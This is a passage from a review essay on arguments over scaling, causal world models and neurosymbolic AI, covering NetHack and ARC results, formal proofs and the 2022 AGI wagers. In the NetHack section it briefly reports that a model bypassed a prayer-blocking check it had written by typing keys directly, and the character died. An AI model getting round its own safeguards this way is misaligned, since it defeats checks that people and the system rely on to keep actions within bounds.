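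That August, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a broader case in *AI and the limits of language*, arguing that most human knowledge isn't linguistic. People learn from handling objects, watching others and looking at maps, and language passes on only a thin summary to readers who already know the world. Unlike Bender and Koller, they allowed that predicting text brings "some genuine understanding", but they thought it would always be shallow. They concluded that a system trained on language alone would not come close to a human mind, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe".

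Some of their evidence was soon out of date. They wrote that language models could explain long division but not do it, and could remember only about a paragraph. LeCun had also said in a January 2022 podcast interview that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within a year, ChatGPT could answer a question about this example. The interview might have put the example into the training data, but ChatGPT could also answer many similar questions that were not well known.

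The claim about goals also looks wrong now that people routinely give AI agents a goal in a sentence and leave them to work on it. The claim about physical skill has held up better. Nobody can learn to surf just by reading about it. Most leading models also no longer train on text alone, so their success isn't evidence that language was enough.

### Theorems and small systems

The causal programme has produced a good deal of mathematics. Its central question is identifiability, or whether the data could have come from only one set of underlying variables, apart from harmless differences such as their order and scale. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that these variables cannot in general be identified without assumptions about the model or the data. They also trained more than 12,000 networks with methods meant to separate the variables, and found that random seeds and settings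 often mattered more than the method.

Researchers later proved what extra information is enough. In 2023 Chandler Squires and colleagues considered linear causal models whose variables are observed only as linear mixtures. They proved that one intervention on each hidden variable is sufficient to recover the model. If even one variable lacks an intervention, different models can produce the same data. Other groups have proved results for non-linear cases, usually with more interventions or stronger assumptions.

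These results are valuable because they give the exact conditions under which the method works. They are hard to apply to the web, where no one knows what the hidden variables are or which ones changed between documents. They also don't show that a network has to identify the true variables to be useful, since many tasks need only a rough model.

The working systems were mostly small. Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, which Bengio presented in the 2019 lecture, divides a network into modules that each follow their own dynamics and exchange information sparingly through attention. The modular network generalised better than a standard recurrent network on several tests, and Bengio reported gains on many Atari games. But in 2022 Sarthak Mittal, Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie tested modular networks on artificial tasks where they knew how the work should be divided among the modules. Correct specialisation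 helped a lot, but ordinary training often failed to produce it.

Many large language models now contain modules, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Developers adopted this design mainly because it saves computing power. Training does not require an expert to match a mechanism in the world, so the design is at best weak support for the programme.

LeCun's approach has gone further in practice. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan a robot arm's movements in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts, which is impressive for so little robot data. At the same time, Meta released IntPhys 2, a test of whether models can identify videos that break the laws of physics. People were nearly perfect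 on it, but current video models, including V-JEPA 2, were close to chance.

### Causal parrots and causal benchmarks

The sceptical case about language models got its name from *Causal Parrots*, a 2023 paper by Matej Zečević and colleagues. They argued that language models cannot be causal, and that they succeed because their training text contains causal statements. A model can learn that the words "altitude affects temperature" go together without learning how altitude affects temperature. On this view, it repeats causal knowledge that people worked out.

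Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported much more favourable results the same year. GPT-4 identified the cause in 97% of a standard set of pairs, such as altitude and temperature, which was 13 points better than the best earlier method. It also got 92% on a test of counterfactual questions. However, GPT-4 was given the names of the variables, while the earlier methods had only the measurements. This made its task a different one, and much easier with background knowledge of the variables. Kıcıman and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could reproduce part of the dataset from memory. They presented its ability to identify causes from variable names as a useful complement to statistical methods, which often need a human expert to supply such knowledge.

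The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both attribute the good answers largely to knowledge in the training text. But most people also learned that smoking causes cancer by reading it, and they still know a causal fact. The more interesting question is whether a model can work out a cause that its training text doesn't state.

In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two tests of this that removed helpful variable names or made them misleading. Corr2Cause tells the model which variables, labeled only with letters, are correlated, and the model must decide what causes what. For example, if A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden causes, C must be an effect of both. Seventeen models did little better than chance. Fine-tuning raised their scores a lot, but the gains shrank when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions,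 much as when models relied on shortcuts in earlier language benchmarks. CLadder gives probabilities and asks about correlations, interventions and counterfactuals. GPT-4 scored 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing, and 70% when the prompt led it through the steps of a formal solution.

In 2025 Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar reported that reasoning models from OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek did far better than earlier models on Corr2Cause without special training, and better still when prompts divided the problem into stages. Finding the possible graphs from a list of independences is a long but mechanical procedure, so a model that can write out its work has a large advantage.

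Also in 2025, Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues tested counterfactual reasoning with questions about short programs. A model had to infer a hidden value from one run before predicting the result of another. Models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were 25–40% less accurate on these questions than on ones that needed only an intervention. Fine-tuning smaller models on worked solutions helped only with similar problems, while the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to new ones.

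In another test, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a task from child psychology, in which the player experiments to find out which objects switch on a machine. The models did well when any one of the right objects was enough, but badly when the machine needed two together. The errors suggest that models bring assumptions from text to the problem even when the evidence contradicts them. Human adults have a similar bias, so the errors don't show that the models lack causal reasoning altogether.

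The ARC-AGI-3 games also require experiments. Tycho can write a program to simulate a game's rules. This program is a world model in LeCun's sense, although a language model writes it in code and it gave only a small advantage.

### Bengio and LeCun after reasoning models

Bengio has largely moved from working on how to build System 2 to working on how to make it safe. In 2023 he shortened his estimate for human-level AI from decades or more to roughly 5 to 20 years. In a November 2024 *Financial Times* article, *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, he treated OpenAI's o1 as real progress towards deliberate reasoning. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory. Its proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. A world model would produce explanations, and a separate part would use them to answer questions with honest probabilities. The design keeps much of the causal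 programme, but now mainly as a way to get trustworthy answers.

LeCun has changed much less. He left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion to develop world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. The evidence for world models is mixed. According to Tech Times, preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 support JEPA's training target with a proof but also show that current models remain brittle. LeCun has also helped apply JEPA to language models. *Semantic Tube Prediction*, by Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, adds a JEPA-style term to their training to help them learn more from the same amount of text.

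LeCun thinks reasoning models are no longer pure language models but still search badly. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes systems that write many candidate answers and have another network choose the best. He calls this "very primitive" search and thinks it should happen in an abstract space instead of in words. His description fits the verifiers and voting of 2021 and 2022 well. It fits later reasoning models less well, since they can notice a mistake and try another approach within a single answer. He also complains that models must train for every situation and look stupid in the ones they missed. This is hard to reconcile with their proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before, but it is easier to defend for robots, because one unusual object can still make them fail.

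Reasoning models do much of what Bengio wanted from System 2. They work in sequence, put their steps into words and can spend longer on harder problems. Their written steps loosely resemble the shared workspace, because each one has to pass through a narrow channel of tokens that all later steps can read, but later steps can also access the network's internal activations from earlier ones.

Developers got large pretrained networks to reason deliberately by rewarding correct answers. They did this without most of the structure that Goyal and Bengio proposed, such as sparse causal graphs and modules that correspond to mechanisms. Bengio was right that System 1 prediction needed an addition, but the addition was much simpler than he expected.

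Scaling hasn't met the demand for efficient learning. A leading model is trained on far more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and then on huge numbers of practice problems. Goyal and Bengio expected their assumptions to matter most where examples are scarce. Developers have mostly avoided that condition by working in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily generate problems and check the answers. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can't make a million attempts, so LeCun's world models may have their best chance in settings like that.

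## Neurosymbolic AI as the proposed alternative

Bengio and LeCun wanted better neural networks, while Marcus and a fairly small group of other researchers wanted to combine networks with symbolic AI, which had dominated the field's first few decades. They called this neurosymbolic AI. Unlike many critics of scaling, who only said what large models lacked, this group had built working systems and can be judged on their results as well as on its arguments.

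### Variables and binding

A symbol is a pattern that stands for something. For example, the binary number 01000001 stands for the letter A. A variable is a placeholder, and binding gives it a value. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) gives the example x = y + 2. Binding y to 12 makes x 14. The rule works just as well when y is 3,871,006, even if nobody has ever added 2 to that number, because applying it doesn't depend on similar examples.

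Marcus had been making this point with an even simpler rule since the 1990s. A learner sees 0010 paired with 0010, 1000 with 1000, and 0110 with 0110, and must then say what goes with 1111. Most people answer 1111 because they infer that the output copies the input. A simple network of that period would output 1110. It had a separate output unit for each digit, and the correct value for the last unit had always been 0. What the network learned about the other three digits didn't carry over to the fourth.

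This was a fair criticism of those networks, but it applies less well to language models, which use the same parameters at every position in a text. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described circuits in language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The circuits work even on random sequences of tokens, so they do something close to binding a variable, and the models learned them just by predicting text. A network won't necessarily learn a general rule for every task, though. GPT-4's trouble with disguised planning problems suggests it hadn't learned one for planning.

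### The case for combining the two

Marcus gave four reasons for hybrids in the Nautilus essay:

- Much of the world's knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and it would be foolish to make a machine relearn it from scratch.
- Deep learning struggled even with arithmetic.
- Symbols are better for many kinds of computation, including long chains of reasoning, database queries and formal verification (proving that a design or program is correct).
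- Networks are black boxes, and symbols could make their decisions easier to explain.

The first reason was already a weak argument against language models, because they learn from text, which includes recipes and history books. It applies better to programs that learn a game by trial and error without reading the manual. The other three were reasonable in 2022, though the one about arithmetic was always likely to become outdated.

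Garcez and Lamb (2020) made a more detailed proposal in *Neurosymbolic AI*. They argued that researchers must settle how a system represents knowledge before asking how it learns or reasons. Networks would store knowledge as lists of numbers, which suit learning from data. Researchers would then extract symbols from the trained network and use them to reason about cases outside the data, and to explain and correct what it had learned. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) places this approach in a history of three waves of AI. In the first, in the 1980s, researchers wrote knowledge down by hand, which was rigorous but inefficient. In the second, from the 2010s, systems learned from data, which was efficient but unsound. The third is supposed to combine the strengths of both.

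"Neurosymbolic" covers very different designs. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted them into six types in a 2020 lecture, which he later published as *The Third AI Summer*. In plain words, with an example of each:

| How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|
| A network takes in symbols and produces symbols | A translation system |
| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo, whose search program used networks to suggest moves and rate positions |
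| A network turns raw input into symbols, and a program reasons about them | A system that answers questions about pictures |
| A symbolic program generates the examples that train a network | A network that learned calculus from generated problems |
| Logical rules determine the structure of the network | IBM's Logical Neural Networks |
| A network calls a symbolic reasoner when it needs one | A chatbot that writes and runs a program |

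Kautz thought the last type had the most potential. The first type is so broad that it includes every language model, since tokens are symbols. By that definition GPT-3 is itself neurosymbolic, so neurosymbolic AI can't be presented as an alternative to it.

### What the hybrids could do

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which Jiayuan Mao and colleagues published in 2019, answered questions about computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. One network located the objects and described each as a list of numbers. Another translated the question into a short program. For "What shape is the red thing left of the sphere?", the program finds the sphere, finds everything to its left, selects the red object, and reports that object's shape. The system learned what "red" looks like from questions and answers, without labels on the objects.

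The neurosymbolic system answered about 99% of the questions correctly after training on a tenth of the images. MAC, a leading neural system, scored about 67% with the same tenth and needed the full set to reach 99%. Advocates had promised this kind of efficiency. But the scenes contained only 96 kinds of object (three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours), and the researchers had written the list of possible program steps themselves. On questions about ordinary photographs, the system scored about 44%, roughly the same as neural systems.

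DreamCoder, by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, wrote programs and built up its own library of reusable parts. It repeated three stages:

1. It searched for a program that solved each task, and a network suggested which functions to try first.
2. It looked for pieces that several solutions shared, and added them to the library as new functions.
3. It trained the network on its solutions and on problems it made up by running random programs from the library.

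DreamCoder builds new functions from the ones it starts with. A solution that would be very long in the original functions can be short in the new ones, which makes it much easier to find. The program learned to sort lists this way, after creating a function that finds the largest number. On a standard set of 108 text-editing problems, it solved about 4% before learning and 80% afterwards. It also learned most of 60 physics formulas from examples. Ellis and colleagues trained it on at most a few hundred tasks in each domain, and each domain needed its own starting functions.

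DeepProbLog, from a group led by KU Leuven in Belgium, combined networks with logic and probability. In its standard test, the system sees two handwritten digits and learns only their sum, never the digits themselves. A network gives a probability p₁(a) that the first image shows the digit a, and p₂(b) that the second shows b. The logic program contains the rule for addition, and adds up all the ways to get the sum s:

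$$P(s) = \sum_{a+b=s} p_1(a)\,p_2(b)$$

If the label is 3, the digits could be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. Training raises the total probability of those four pairs, and over many examples the network learns to read digits. Longer numbers are harder because the number of possible readings grows exponentially with the number of digits. Two four-digit numbers contain eight images, which have 100 million possible readings. In a 2023 comparison by Emile van Krieken and colleagues, DeepProbLog scored 97% with one-digit numbers and 95% with two-digit numbers, but ran out of time with four-digit numbers. Their own approximate method worked with numbers of up to 15 digits.

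IBM's Logical Neural Networks made each neuron part of a logical formula and recorded a lower and an upper limit on how true that part was. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, the rules or data contain a contradiction, and a person can see where. IBM used these networks in a system that answered questions from a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. The system had the best published results on two benchmarks in 2021, but it scored about 31% on one of them, which had 150 test questions.

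The results were real, but the systems mostly stayed within the kinds of problems they were designed for. Someone had to supply the program steps, the starting functions or the rule for addition, and nobody knew how to specify the equivalent for ordinary conversation. The computation needed to search through programs or logical possibilities also grows very quickly as problems get larger. Both problems were less severe for language models, since a user could describe a new task in a sentence. By 2023, researchers building on DreamCoder were using language models to propose the programs.

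### The NetHack Challenge

Symbolic AI had its best result of the period in a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon drawn in text characters. To win, the player must go down about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and get back out. Each game has a new dungeon, death is permanent, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest with 483 registered entrants and separate prizes for neural and symbolic programs. Programs could use all 113 keyboard commands and had to play every type of character, from strong Valkyries to weak Tourists. The organisers ran each finalist's program through 4,096 games at a time. They ranked programs by games won and then by median score. No program won a game, so median score decided the ranking.

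Symbolic programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. Its programmers had written separate strategies for exploring, fighting, healing and eating, and rules for when one should interrupt another. A starving character, for example, would eat a fresh corpse if it was safe, or else try its stored food, and pray as a last resort, at most once every 500 turns.

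Marcus inferred that the symbolic programs had won because a player can't memorise a dungeon that changes every time. He thought success requires understanding the things in the game and their abstract relations, and that deep learning does poorly on anything new. Hambro and colleagues offer the narrower explanation that the programmers knew NetHack and could write their knowledge into the code, while the networks had to discover strategies from rare rewards. Nobody had a good way to give a network the advice that human players get from the game's wiki.

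The second explanation seems better to me, because the contest pitted expert knowledge against trial and error as much as symbols against networks. It was also a poor test of scale, since the best fully neural team trained its networks on 16 graphics processors, compared with about 10,000 for GPT-3. The results didn't support hybrids in particular either, because the winner of the neural track, RAPH, was itself a hybrid and lost badly to rules alone. RAPH used hand-written rules to choose what to do and a trained network to handle the fighting.

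AutoAscend was also far from mastering the game. Its median score was only a little above what players call a beginner's score, while the average winning human game scores about 7 million. *LuckyMera* (2023) notes that an earlier symbolic program, BotHack, had won the game, but mostly by exploiting a flaw that the developers later removed.

### NetHack after 2021

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) reported in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* that symbolic bots had more than four times the median score of neural ones, presumably comparing AutoAscend with fully neural entries. Their own networks, trained to imitate AutoAscend, did considerably better than earlier neural players, but they concluded that scaling alone would not close the gap. Jens Tuyls and colleagues were more optimistic the same year, finding that imitation improved smoothly as computing power grew. In 2024 Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues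 doubled the best neural score to over 10,000, though only for one of the easier characters.

Language models played very badly at first, even though their training data included the game's wiki. A common measure of their progress, as Epoch AI explains, uses the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level a model reaches to estimate how likely a person who got that far would be to win. The best models averaged under 2% in late 2024. By 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 20.6% in the best of its five games on the public leaderboard, according to *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own system used GPT-5.6 and kept a complete log that the model could search with code. It reached 25.7% in one game, and 40.8% when it could play the same dungeon five times. These scores come from the luckiest runs. On average, the best of five tries scored 24.5% with the log and 13.5%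 without it.

Language models play games much better with ready-made symbolic skills. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues gave 14 models a library of 78 hand-written routines, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster, to use instead of single keystrokes. Average progress nearly tripled and the cost per game fell by 86%. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with the routines and in 3% without them.

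Models can now write such routines themselves. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had models play games in batches of ten and revise a collection of notes and Python programs between batches. Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. One of its programs blocked prayer unless the character was in serious trouble, much like AutoAscend's rule about starvation. In an early game, the model bypassed that check by typing the keys directly, and the character died.

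The code doesn't explain all the improvement. After ten rounds, Claude Opus 5 had written three times as much tool code as Opus 5.5, but it scored 1,919 on the same games, while Opus 5.5 scored 9,015. Ten games is a small sample, and Opus 5.5 had been better from the start, but its early lead also suggests that the quality of the network matters a great deal.

It's still unclear whether a language model has overtaken AutoAscend. Singh and colleagues tested models only on Valkyries, one of the easiest characters, and gave them an expert guide, whereas AutoAscend's 5,300 covers every character. A fair comparison would test both on the same games. None of these systems has come close to winning regularly, so on NetHack, at least, the symbolic programs of 2021 have held up unusually well.

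### Geometry and formal proofs

The best-known hybrids solve mathematics problems. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, combined a small language model with a program that applies the rules of geometry. The program first deduces everything it can from the diagram. If that isn't enough, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as a point or a line, and the program tries again. In a proof that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, for example, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. This splits the triangle into two matching halves, which lets the program finish the proof.

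AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9. Its deduction program solved 14 without the language model, and 18 with hand-written rules for what to add to the diagram. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues combined the deduction program with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 21 without a neural network. Symbolic methods alone could therefore solve most of the problems, though they needed the language model to reach 25.

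AlphaProof covered other branches of mathematics. A language model proposed proof steps, and the proof checker Lean accepted or rejected them. Because Lean accepts only valid proofs, DeepMind could use it to reward the model over millions of practice problems. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean's formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

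A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and OpenAI said its model had used no tools. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that reliable reasoning needs an explicit symbolic component. The companies haven't fully disclosed how they trained the systems, so a symbolic checker may have helped during training, but the models didn't need one to find their answers.

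Marcus's point about formal verification, however, has held up better than anything else on his list. The start-up Harmonic solved as many of the 2025 problems with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. Lean has also become more valuable as proofs have got longer, because a computer can check a proof that is too long for any person to read through.

### Whether using a tool makes a model a hybrid

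Marcus had argued for thirty years for reconciling neural networks with symbols. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he claimed victory because both models could write programs and run them in a code interpreter. Kautz has moved in the same direction. His University of Virginia project page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes the aim as "giving large language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools" and lists his 2025 paper *Tools Are All You Need*.

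There is decent evidence that the tools matter. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored about 25% on very hard exam questions without tools and 39% with them, although the tools included web search as well as Python. Fox and colleagues isolated the effect better by adding, one at a time, ways for GPT-5.5 to use its log of the ARC-AGI-3 games. It scored 23% when it could only read files, 27% when it could also search them for patterns, and 38% when it could also run Python.

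Supporters of scaling can answer that any capable model may use a code interpreter, as a mathematician may use a calculator. GPT-2 would have gained nothing from the same interpreter. The network changed: it learned to program mostly from text and practice, without anyone having to build variables or binding into it.

The benefit of an explicit program may also shrink as models improve. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared two versions of an agent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. One wrote its theory of the game as a program and checked it, and the other kept the theory as text. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the program version scored 99.0 and the text version 92.3. When the model spent more effort on reasoning, the scores were 98.8 and 96.0. This is only weak evidence of a trend, because the program version had almost no room to improve.

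A model that runs a program is a hybrid by Kautz's definition, but calling it one doesn't establish which theory predicted the result. A more relevant test is how much of the ability remains without the tool. Models lose most of their ability to do very long multiplications, but they kept their ability to solve the 2025 Olympiad problems. A model could also still write a proof too long for people to read, but without a tool to check it, nobody would know whether to believe it.

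Advocates also expected hybrids to learn from less data and to explain their outputs, and *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* still gives these as the main reasons to want them. A chatbot with a code interpreter offers little of either. It needed an enormous amount of text to learn to program, and people can read the programs it writes but can't see why it writes them. Marcus was right that symbolic software would remain essential, but his diagnosis of the networks' flaws has much weaker support.

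### A solver with no network

Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested how well symbolic methods work without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, tackles ARC's coloured grid puzzles by searching for the short program that best accounts for the example grids. It repeatedly alters its most promising candidates, and hand-written pattern detectors for basic ideas, such as movement and counting, guide the search. A person can read every step of the program it finds.

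AlexNot scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a respectable score for a program that uses 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on the same test at about 390,000 times the cost. The comparison is rough because AlexNot's score is on the public puzzles.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest. The combined system scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, compared with the winning score of 24% the year before, though the hidden puzzles may have been different. Case and Danger take this as evidence that the two approaches work better together, and say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Their result shows that a solver can do some of this reasoning with almost no data or computing power, which no large model has done.

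## The essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" and the wagers of 2022

Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" came out in Nautilus in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Much of it was about scaling, and near the end Marcus made his case for hybrids. Most people remember the essay for its title, which was stronger than the text, where Marcus wrote only that the field "may already be running into scaling limits".

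### The arguments against scaling

Marcus wrote that Kaplan and colleagues' curves measure how well a model predicts words, not the comprehension that AI needs. He added that the curves are observations, not laws of nature, and might stop holding, as Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, arguably had. He read recent reports from DeepMind and Google as signs that scaling had already started to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also described deep learning as a technique for recognising patterns, good enough for tagging holiday photos but not for driving or reading scans, where one mistake about an unusual case can kill someone.

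The comparison with Moore's law is fair but gives no reason to expect a break soon. Chip makers kept to that trend for decades, and OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling in late 2026. At the time, people could check only the claim about recent reports.

Marcus cited a Google paper as concluding that bigger models become more fluent but no more trustworthy. The paper, by Romal Thoppilan and colleagues, described LaMDA, a family of chatbot models with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated the models' replies for quality, safety and "groundedness", the share of factual claims that a reliable source supports. Without fine-tuning, larger models scored higher on quality and groundedness but not on safety. Thoppilan and colleagues thought groundedness may have risen because larger models can remember more obscure facts. Marcus was therefore right that size alone did not improve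 safety, but he understated its benefit to factual accuracy.

He also left out the paper's main result, that fine-tuning on the crowd workers' judgements and letting the model look things up improved safety and raised groundedness to 73%. The LaMDA paper is good evidence that size alone wasn't enough, but it does little to show that deep learning was hitting a wall, because Thoppilan and colleagues had found a way to keep improving the model with little extra training. His summary fits DeepMind's Gopher better, since size had helped that model least with logic and mathematics.

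### The replies

Most of the famous replies to the essay were jokes. Marcus (2025) recalls in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that Sam Altman asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic" and that LeCun wrote that not even cars with AI driving assistance were hitting walls. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, said that "The Game is Over" and that the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient.

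Geoffrey Hinton, whom Marcus had criticised by name, responded on a podcast that June. According to TechLife's *Gary Marcus Publicly Yells That Hinton And Musk*, Hinton said that anyone who thinks deep learning has hit a wall should list the things it can't do, and that deep learning would do them within five years. LeCun and Browning, replying in the magazine *Noema*, accepted that people manipulate symbols but argued that a network might learn to do so, whereas Marcus thought the machinery for it had to be there from the start.

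Hinton's proposal was good because a list can turn out to be wrong. Marcus was already making lists, first for pictures and then for general intelligence.

### Pictures of several things at once

In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. It could paint an astronaut on a horse in almost any style, but it did much worse when a description gave several objects different properties or specified a relation between them.

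In an analysis they called "very preliminary", Marcus, Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried 14 deliberately difficult prompts and looked at ten pictures for each. One was for a barefoot Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington, in boots, does chin-ups. Five of the 14 prompts produced at least one completely correct picture, but none produced ten.

That August, Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman of Harvard ran a larger and more systematic test of DALL-E 2. They chose 15 basic relations, some physical, such as "in" and "under", and some between agents, such as "pushing" and "helping". They wrote five prompts for each relation, usually with randomly chosen objects, and asked 169 people which pictures matched the prompts. On average, people accepted only about 22% of the pictures, but the rate depended heavily on how ordinary the scene was. It was 87% for a child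 touching a bowl and 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. A program that understood "touching" should have done about equally well on both, so DALL-E 2 was probably relying on which things usually appear together.

DALL-E 2's design helps to explain this failure. It used a network called CLIP to turn the prompt into a list of numbers, and other networks turned those numbers into a picture. CLIP had been trained to match photographs with their captions. The wrong captions it had to rule out mostly mentioned different things altogether, so it could usually find the right one without registering who was doing what to whom. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues later found that networks of this kind often couldn't tell a caption from the same words in a scrambled order. This is another case of shortcut learning, and it suggests that the fault lay partly in CLIP's training method and not in neural networks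 as such.

### Scott Alexander's picture wager

Alexander had met the same problem while trying to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, and predicted that better models would soon fix it. A reader called Vitor replied that the problem looked "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence, and offered to bet. *My Bet* set out the agreement in June 2022. They staked $100 on five prompts:

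- a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

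Alexander would win if the best available program got at least three of them right in every detail by June 1, 2025, with ten attempts at each.

Alexander claimed victory after three months because Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the five prompts. But Imagen's developers didn't let it draw people, so the prompts had asked for robots instead. Vitor and other readers objected to the substitution and to some of the details, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new picture generator based on GPT-4o, and it succeeded on all five prompts. Alexander claimed victory again that July, and the second claim stood.

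He was clearly right that the problem was temporary, but it is less clear that size solved it. In support of his view, Google's researchers had found that enlarging the part of Imagen that processes the prompt improved the pictures more than enlarging the part that generates them. But OpenAI credited much of the improvement in DALL-E 3, its 2023 successor to DALL-E 2, to training on longer and more accurate captions. The 2025 generator abandoned the old design and produced pictures with the language model itself.

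### The offers to Elon Musk

On May 30, 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that 2029 felt like a "pivotal year" and that he would be surprised not to have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then (The Next Web, *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet*, 2022). In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 against it. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five tasks, drawn up by Marcus and Davis, in 2029. Within days, other people had raised the pool to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, 2022), but Musk didn't answer.

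Two years later Marcus added that a single system had to do all three. This requirement makes the test considerably harder, because a robot that cooks and a program that checks proofs might otherwise be separate products. He presented the change as a clarification, and it did not affect any existing wager because nobody had accepted the bet.

In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars this time, and *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* reported that the investor Damion Hankejh had raised the offer to $10 million. *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* pointed out that Marcus could easily win, since he needed only one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI couldn't. Musk ignored that offer as well, and would have lost. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything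 digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

### The wager with Miles Brundage

In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted Marcus's bet, wagering that AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if he lost, and Brundage would give $20,000 if he lost. On money alone, the bet was worth taking only if Brundage was more than 91% confident of winning.

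A panel of judges will decide. They may count a task that nobody has attempted, if they think it feasible for about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The ten tasks leave out robotics but include the other four from the offer to Musk:

| Task | Musk offer (2029) | Brundage bet (2027) | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its characters and plot | yes | yes | Not settled |
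| Answer questions about a new novel reliably | yes | yes | Not settled, probably close |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | yes | no | Not met |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | yes | yes | Not shown |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | yes | yes | Probably met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries with nothing invented | no | yes | Not settled |
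| Learn almost any new video game within hours | no | yes | Not met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | no | yes | Not settled |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | no | yes | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | no | yes | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | no | yes | Arguable |

The wagers are hard to judge mainly because neither sets a score that counts as "reliably". In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues tested models on 67 recent novels, using pairs of nearly identical statements, one true and one false. The best model, GPT-4o, judged both statements correctly for 56% of pairs, where guessing would have given 25%. Models have improved enormously since. Films are harder to test. When Hoffmann asked about benchmarks in *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus gave the example of an audience that realises near the end of a film that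 a basic assumption about its world was false. A model could get that twist from reviews in its training data, so the film has to be new.

The requirement that code be "bug-free" is even stricter. In February 2026 AI agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into processor instructions and would take a person weeks or months to write. The compiler worked but still had faults. Most human programmers would fail this test too. The seL4 operating-system kernel, one of the few programs of about that length that people have proved to match their specifications, took some 20 person-years to verify.

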